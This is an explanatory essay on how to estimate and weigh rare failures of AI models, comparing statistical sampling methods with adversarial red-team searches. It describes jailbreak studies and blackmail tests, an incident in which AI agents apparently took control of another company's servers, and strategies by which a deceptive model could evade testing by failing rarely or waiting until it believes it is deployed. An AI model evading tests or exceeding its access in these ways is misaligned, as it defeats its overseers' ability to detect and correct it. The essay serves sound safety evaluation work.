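For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

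The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale). Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

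Jones and colleagues also tested innocent contexts, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may differ from what the model would do as an agent.

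The worst context matters most to an attacker who can use it repeatedly. To estimate the risk across all users, Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model responds once to each context. This probability can be high even if every elicitation probability is tiny.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why these forecasts go wrong. Random variation among the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the finding that about two-thirds of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues weren't too low. But the forecast can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of context. If one context in 10,000 is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The forecast then reflects only the other contexts, while a million conversations in use would include about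 100 of the dangerous ones.

The same problem can occur with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. To correct this, they fine-tuned a model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

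Small samples can also make these estimates misleading. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer as they get higher. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change this rate a great deal, but the difference shrank 30-fold with 30,000 prompts. The pilot had passed a standard check of how well the fitted curve matched the data. Jones and colleagues estimate a different quantity, but their method also relies on a few extreme scores.

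Researchers can also extrapolate from a less safe model to a safer one, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) do in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then reverse the change and continue past the original model until failures become common. In their main example, the model must complete a line of code that compares secret tokens, and it fails if it uses a comparison whose running time could leak information.

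At a point 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, where one step is the size of the change that fine-tuning made, 124 of 1,024 responses failed. The token probabilities of the failed responses also show how quickly the failure rate changes with distance, so one batch is enough to estimate both the rate and its slope. If each step back divided the rate by six, the fine-tuned model would fail about 6 times in a million. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

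This method works only if the less safe model fails in the same ways as the model under test. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a similar approach, gives an example of how it could fail. The model under test might insult users with the word "buffoon", while the less safe model tends to use "numbskull". Mixing the two models makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so the extrapolation could badly underestimate how often the model under test insults users.

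### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Eshra and colleagues use splitting in RARETRAP, their method for estimating how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. They start with 1,000 random contexts and keep the 10% with the most severe responses. The mildest response in that group sets the first threshold. They make small random changes to the numbers used to generate the kept contexts, and reject any change that takes the response below the threshold. This gives them a new set of 1,000 contexts whose responses all meet the threshold. They repeat the process with the most severe 10% of that set, and continue until the next threshold would reach the level that counts as a failure.

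The estimate is

p₀^(m−1) · n/N

where p₀ is the share kept at each level, m − 1 is the number of completed levels, and *n* of the *N* contexts in the final set fail. With p₀ = 0.1, five completed levels and 30% of the final set failing, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. This would take 5,500 runs of the model, since each level reuses 100 contexts and adds 900. Direct sampling would need about 33 million runs to see 100 failures.

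In one of Eshra and colleagues' tests of RARETRAP, a response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as a failure if it exceeded 20,000 tokens. The intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The estimated chance of passing the last of these was one in a thousand, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was 3.35 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases and found close agreement. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these cases covered, which probably doesn't extend to 3 in a million.

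Splitting needs a measure of how close a response is to failure. Length provides one, because a 9,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 900-token response is. But as Yang and colleagues point out, many serious failures are yes-or-no events, such as an agent deleting important data. If a model misbehaves only when it sees an exact password, a nearly correct password may produce an ordinary response, leaving no measure of closeness for splitting to use.

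*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a rare response to one context by splitting responses while the model is still writing them. The method pauses a group of unfinished responses at several points and uses the model's internal activity to sort them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Those that seem more likely to fail get more continuations, and common harmless ones get fewer. Each unfinished response carries a share of the total probability, so when one with a weight of 1/100 is split into four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/400. Poor sorting makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the original model writes every token.

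*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also covers responses to a fixed prompt. Its approach makes local changes to existing responses. When Yang and colleagues tried it, they found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000. A failure that looks nothing like the existing responses is hard to reach through small changes.

| | Rare contexts | Rare responses to one context |
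|---|---|---|
| **Importance sampling** | Wu and Hilton; Kim and colleagues | Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |
| **Extrapolation** | Jones and colleagues | Reichherzer and colleagues |
| **Splitting** | Eshra and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |

A developer who wants a rate for everyday use has to account for both kinds of rarity.

### Where the estimates break down

An estimation method can be right on average even if almost every estimate it gives is wrong. Suppose that, in the earlier example where 400 of 1,000 samples failed, there is a second kind of conversation that is just as common in ordinary use as the first. The model always fails in it, but the search produces it only once in a billion samples. The true failure rate is now 1.4 in a million, but almost every run of the search would still give an estimate of 0.4 in a million. About one run in a million would include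 the second kind, which would have a weight of 1,000 and raise that run's estimate to about 100%.

Kim and colleagues limit such weights by mixing in samples from the reference distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents implausibly high estimates, but 100 samples from the reference distribution are still very unlikely to include a one-in-a-million failure.

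Often a search finds no failures at all. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that searching inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs in the setting Wu and Hilton introduced. Applying splitting to the model's internal activity instead produced fewer zeros but required them to assume a distribution for that activity. A method that tends to overestimate is safer when a missed failure would be catastrophic, so the best method depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates.

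Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that also estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to find an input that causes it. The evidence for such methods so far comes from very small networks.

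A more ordinary obstacle is that nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular message, or that a human red teamer will think of it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define the reference distribution. This would supply the probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to messages from the generative model, which may differ from those of real users.

A developer with access to real conversations can sometimes count all the conversations of a given kind instead. Suppose a search finds dangerous advice about combining two particular drugs. If a classifier finds 50 conversations about this combination among 10 million, and the model fails in 8% of its responses when the developer replays them, these conversations contribute about 4 failures per 10 million conversations. But if the classifier also wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other conversations, it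 adds about 100 false matches to the 50 real ones, so someone needs to check all the matches.

The judge's mistakes distort the estimate most where weights are large. A false alarm among conversations that the search oversampled a million-fold adds almost nothing to the estimate. But if the 1,000 samples include 100 ordinary ones with a weight of about 10, one false alarm among those raises the estimate from 4 in 10 million to about 1%, which is 25,000 times too high. With a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, this would happen in about one run in ten. A person can catch such errors by checking the few flagged responses with the largest weights.

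Splitting is vulnerable in a different way, because contexts that fool the judge survive each round and multiply. Eshra and colleagues avoided this by counting tokens and repeated phrases instead of using a judge. The scale of a judge's scores can also distort extrapolation. Zhou's toxicity classifier couldn't give a score above 1, so many toxic responses scored just below it. As a result, the curve fit poorly and made extreme scores seem much more common than they were, until Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale.

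Even an accurate estimate is relevant only to the extent that its reference distribution resembles the contexts of interest. Jones and colleagues assume that test contexts and later ones come from the same source, but note that real attackers may adapt to the model. In the RARETRAP tests, a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial contexts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of extremely long output was 54.5% when the model's own vocabulary shaped the contexts and 0.93% when another model's vocabulary did. Eshra and colleagues warn that such figures aren't deployment rates.

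How people use a model also changes. If a news story made questions about the two drugs ten times as common, failures on those questions would rise from 4 to about 40 in 10 million conversations. A developer who had recorded the share of such conversations separately from the 8% failure rate could update the estimate by measuring that share again, without another search, provided the new questions resembled the old ones.

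## How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

A test result is evidence about a model only if some kinds of model would be more likely to produce it than others. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis 1) / P(result | hypothesis 2)

A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of hypothesis 1 unchanged, while a result with a ratio of 100 multiplies them by 100.

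### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails once in 10,000 innocent conversations, once in 10 million, or once in 10 billion. Suppose also that a strong search for failures would find one 99% of the time in all three cases. The developer could also sample 100,000 innocent conversations.

| Probability of the result if the model fails once in | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
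|---|---|---|---|
| **The search succeeds** | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| **The sample contains at least one failure** | 99.995% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| **The sample contains no failures** | 0.0045% | 99.0% | 99.999% |

If the adversarial search succeeds, the developer learns that the failure exists. But success is equally likely under all the rates being compared (the likelihood ratio between any two is 1), so the developer learns nothing about how often the failure happens.

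The sample easily distinguishes between the first two failure rates, one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. Finding at least one failure favours the higher rate by about 100 to 1, and finding no failures favours the lower rate by about 22,000 to 1.

The same sample is almost useless for telling a failure rate of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion. It would probably contain no failures at either rate, and that result would favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. A failure would favour the higher rate by about 1,000 to 1, but the chance of seeing one is at most 1%. The developer would need to sample about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at the higher rate.

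Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does similar calculations for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. If the model fails on none of them, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.005% over 0.01% by only about 1.03 to 1.

Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are fairly common, but readers can easily miss that a single failure can also be evidence of safety at these rates. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so exactly one failure is about seven times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time.

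### When a failed search is the informative result

A search that almost always succeeds provides little evidence when it succeeds, but it may provide a lot when it fails. Suppose a search would break a poorly defended model 99% of the time and a well-defended one 50% of the time. Success is then only about twice as likely if the model is poorly defended, whereas failure is 50 times as likely if it is well defended.

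This works only if the search is less likely to succeed against the safer model. In the worked example, the search would fail 1% of the time whatever the model's everyday failure rate is, so even a failed search would not be evidence about that rate.

A single search provides a lot of evidence when it is much more likely to succeed against an unsafe model than a safe one. If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed search favours safety by 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%.

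To estimate how often a search succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the weakness. The two models that FAR.AI's toolkit broke partly serve this purpose for the two it didn't break. But if the model under test recognizes the test and the control doesn't, the search is less likely to expose the weakness than results on the control suggest, and a failed search is weaker evidence of safety.

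The effort a search takes can also distinguish between systems when every search succeeds. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But an expert needed only 10 minutes to get one system to help with biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A one-hour search would have broken the first system but probably not the second. Part of the difference may come from patching, since the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness.

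### Harm to ordinary users

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur shows that the developer should release the model only if the evidence favours safety by at least 100 to 1. Suppose also that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, 915 prompts without a failure are enough. If it fails 0.01% of the time, the developer needs about 92,000.

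Tests for harm to ordinary users should use prompts from ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of hostile prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The hostile prompts had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. Finding no failures on hostile prompts does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary conversations unless someone can show how the two are related.

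Adversarial search can still protect ordinary users by revealing failures too rare to appear in a modest sample. The developer can then look for those failures in real conversations.

### Misuse by determined attackers

A failure rate averaged over ordinary conversations is weak evidence about misuse, because attackers choose their contexts. It is more useful to know how much effort an attack takes, how reliably it works and how much harm it makes possible.

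*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that found harmful responses in days rather than months. A panel of five AI judges confirmed 1,315 from Claude Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These counts depend on how many attacks the researchers ran, so they aren't failure rates. But Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many as Fable 5, even though the researchers used half as many families of attack on it. The study concludes that developers shouldn't assume a new version is as safe as the last one.

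FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is consistent with the study because an attack that works on a few requests isn't universal. Such an attack may be enough for someone who needs one piece of dangerous information, but someone who needs help through a long project would want a more reliable one.

The company's own model may also be the wrong one to examine. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well that model resists attack, but a government trying to prevent a chemical attack needs to know about the least resistant model that is capable enough to help.

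### A rare catastrophic act by the model itself

Some failures would be so harmful that even one is unacceptable. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano considers how to train an agent to avoid them. There are far too many possible environments to test the agent in all of them before each real task, so Christiano instead has an adversary try to cause a catastrophe. If the adversary succeeds, the agent trains on the result and the process starts again. The agent begins the real task only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

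Adversarial search is meant to use an adversary so good that if it can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. The reassurance therefore comes entirely from failed searches, and its strength depends on how good the adversary is. Christiano doesn't think the method can work by itself.

For a context to count, Christiano also requires that the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and that what it observed was plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle it. Plausible observations can be improbable. An agent that runs a power station should cope with a once-in-a-century emergency, and an agent that reads web pages should cope with hostile text. But a list of numbers that corresponds to no text, fed directly into the network, wouldn't count if nobody could supply one while the agent was in use.

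The condition on decisions matters too. A commenter on the post observes that some environments would produce a catastrophe whatever the agent did, so no agent could pass if we judged only by outcomes.

Planning for the worst case has several justifications, which support different kinds of test:

- **An opponent is looking for the weak point.** The opponent could be an attacker, or a model seeking a harmful plan that its overseers will miss. It is then no comfort that only a tiny share of contexts or plans are dangerous. This is a reason to search.
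- **Most of the possibilities may be bad even without an opponent.** If most of the models that training could produce were dangerous, a developer would probably get a dangerous one. But if half were safe, the developer would have an even chance. Here the proportion matters, so frequencies do too.
- **A safeguard that works in the worst case also works in milder ones.** Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a system that is secure under this assumption is secure without it.
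- **Many unlikely failures can add up.** Each of a hundred possible failures may be improbable, while the chance that at least one of them happens is high.

Calling a scenario far-fetched is therefore a good objection to only some worst-case arguments. The objection is weak if an opponent could bring the scenario about, and stronger if the scenario would have to arise by chance.

The Alignment Research Center argues that adversarial search can miss the failures that matter most, because a catastrophic action can be too rare for testers to find but still likely to happen at some point while the model is in use. The center suggests treating a red team as a random process and estimating its chance of finding a catastrophe, even if it has never found one.

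This could help identify a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. Even a deceptive model that was very good at recognizing tests would occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity. The center thinks an honest model would be far less likely to take a catastrophic action, because such actions are too complex to take by accident. An imprecise estimate might therefore be enough to tell the two apart. But a deceptive model could wait for an event that testers can't reproduce, such as someone solving a particular cryptographic puzzle. The center acknowledged that its methods hadn't yet outperformed importance sampling.

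Daniel Ziegler, then at Redwood Research, gives a reason to measure both ordinary reliability and resistance to attack. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he describes two strategies a deceptive model could use. It could misbehave at random, so rarely that testing would probably miss it, and eventually do so in deployment. Or it could wait for a striking change that showed it was no longer in training. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs is some evidence against the random strategy, and difficulty finding a successful attack is some evidence against the waiting strategy.

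Ziegler's own experiment suggests that improving one measure needn't improve the other. His team trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Training on people's attempts to fool the filter made it somewhat harder to fool in those ways, but didn't measurably reduce its errors on ordinary stories. The filter was not a deceptive agent, so the experiment shows only that one kind of reliability can improve without the other.

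Real incidents can provide evidence before a catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained full control of at least one. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A developer worried about a rare, severe act should therefore give considerable weight to milder acts of the same kind, without waiting to see whether they are common.

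### Claims about character

Ordinary conversations are often poor evidence of a model's character because good and bad models would respond the same way. A model with a hidden disposition to seek power would presumably still give a correct recipe for soup. If both kinds of model are equally likely to do so, the likelihood ratio for each recipe is 1, and even a million correct recipes would not help distinguish them.

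A few situations in which good and bad models would behave differently can be much more informative than many in which they would behave alike. Suppose a model with bad values would hide a mistake in half of the cases where it could benefit, and a model with good values would do so in 5% of them. Five honest reports in independent situations would favour good values by about 25 to 1. Researchers usually have to construct such situations, which favours adversarial search.

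The reports would be much weaker evidence if a bad model could recognize the situations as tests. When a model does fail, comparing its behavior across versions of the situation, as in the blackmail tests, is better evidence of its motives than the failure rate in one version. Failures that need little search, involve no deception and recur across different situations should carry the most weight, while one bad response to an obscure string of text should carry very little.

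### The case for giving search priority

People who favour adversarial search can begin by arguing that attacks are part of real use. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes Russian-language groups using OpenAI's models to try to improve malware, including programs that steal login details. A reference distribution that leaves out such users doesn't describe how people use the model.

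An adversarial search can change the distribution of inputs a model receives, because an attack it finds can become common after someone publishes it. Singling out a particular 20-token string takes 312 bits, so the string would essentially never occur by chance. But if someone posts it on a forum and it then appears in one conversation in 100,000, singling out those conversations takes only 17 bits.

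*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models this process using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. In the model, a few popular jailbreaks come to dominate each day's attacks. This is weaker evidence than observed traffic, because the researchers assumed that users choose jailbreaks largely by popularity. The model also doesn't estimate what share of all conversations contain a jailbreak.

The argument that attacks spread once they are found assumes that people want what the attack produces. People have much more reason to share an attack that gets a model to help with malware than a string that makes it give them bad medical advice, so the bad advice could remain as rare as it was before the search.

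Another argument for adversarial search is that future conversations may not resemble past ones, because developers give models new tools and users find new uses for them. A random sample of past conversations can't include a situation that hasn't occurred yet, whereas a tester can invent one. The invented situation may never occur, but that matters less if the aim is to discover what could go wrong rather than how often it will.

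The best reason to give adversarial search priority is probably that some failures are irreversible. A developer can release a model, observe its failure rate and fix the problem if the failures are recoverable, but there may be no chance to learn from a failure that could do permanent damage on a vast scale. In that case, searching has value even when most of the failures it finds would never have happened.

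### The case for giving natural failures priority

Natural failures occur without an adversary, so identifying attackers and banning their accounts would not have helped Allan Brooks, whose own conversation led him into a delusion. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a natural failure in one of every 100,000 would occur 1,000 times a day. An attack that only ten people know about could do less harm, even if it were much easier to reproduce.

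Developers can also check predictions based on sampling. In a small comparison by OpenAI, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, while challenging prompts did so 54% of the time. Failures found by adversarial search have no comparable record of predicting how often failures occur in everyday use.

A search's success rate depends heavily on how hard the searcher tries and on what counts as success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 chances per request and the older one had one, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

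Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, with its responses set to be more random. With 50 tries per request, they got at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests. The two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repeated tries.

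These problems make success rates hard to compare, but they don't cast doubt on a confirmed failure. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. Natural failure rates have a weakness too, since they depend on the period, the users and the judge.

Neither case shows that one kind of evidence always deserves more weight. Adversarial search deserves priority if someone would benefit from triggering the failure or if one occurrence would be irreversible. For recoverable failures that nobody would cause on purpose, how often they occur in everyday use should usually decide how urgently a developer acts.

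### What a report of a failure should state

Readers can weigh a failure only if they know where it came from. A report should state how the tester found the context, how much search this took, how plausible the context is, and what reference distribution any failure rate applies to. For three failures discussed earlier, the answers would be:

| | Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 |
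|---|---|---|---|
| **How the tester found the context** | Random draw from ChatGPT conversations | Researchers wrote a scenario to bring out misbehaviour | Random combinations of known techniques |
| **Amount of search** | None | Repeated revision of the prompts | 1,000 combinations, of which 63 worked |
| **Plausibility** | Real users' requests | Innocent user, contrived circumstances | Plausible only from an attacker |
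| **Reference distribution** | Chats of users who shared their data | Repeated runs of one scenario | Combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit |

When reporting the amount of search, testers should count failed attempts, earlier versions of the scenario, and any work that went into the attacker's tools. If they sampled several responses to each context, they should also say whether the rate counts contexts or responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which said that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers couldn't tell what share of the responses were harmful.

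The report should also give the judge's error rates separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge tends to miss failures in one model and raise false alarms about the other, the measured failure rates could be 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The requests need checking too. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, and answering it would not be a failure.

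A report of a search that finds nothing should include the same details, plus the search's success rate against a positive control. Kaur points out that if an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply, the report should count them as a single trial.
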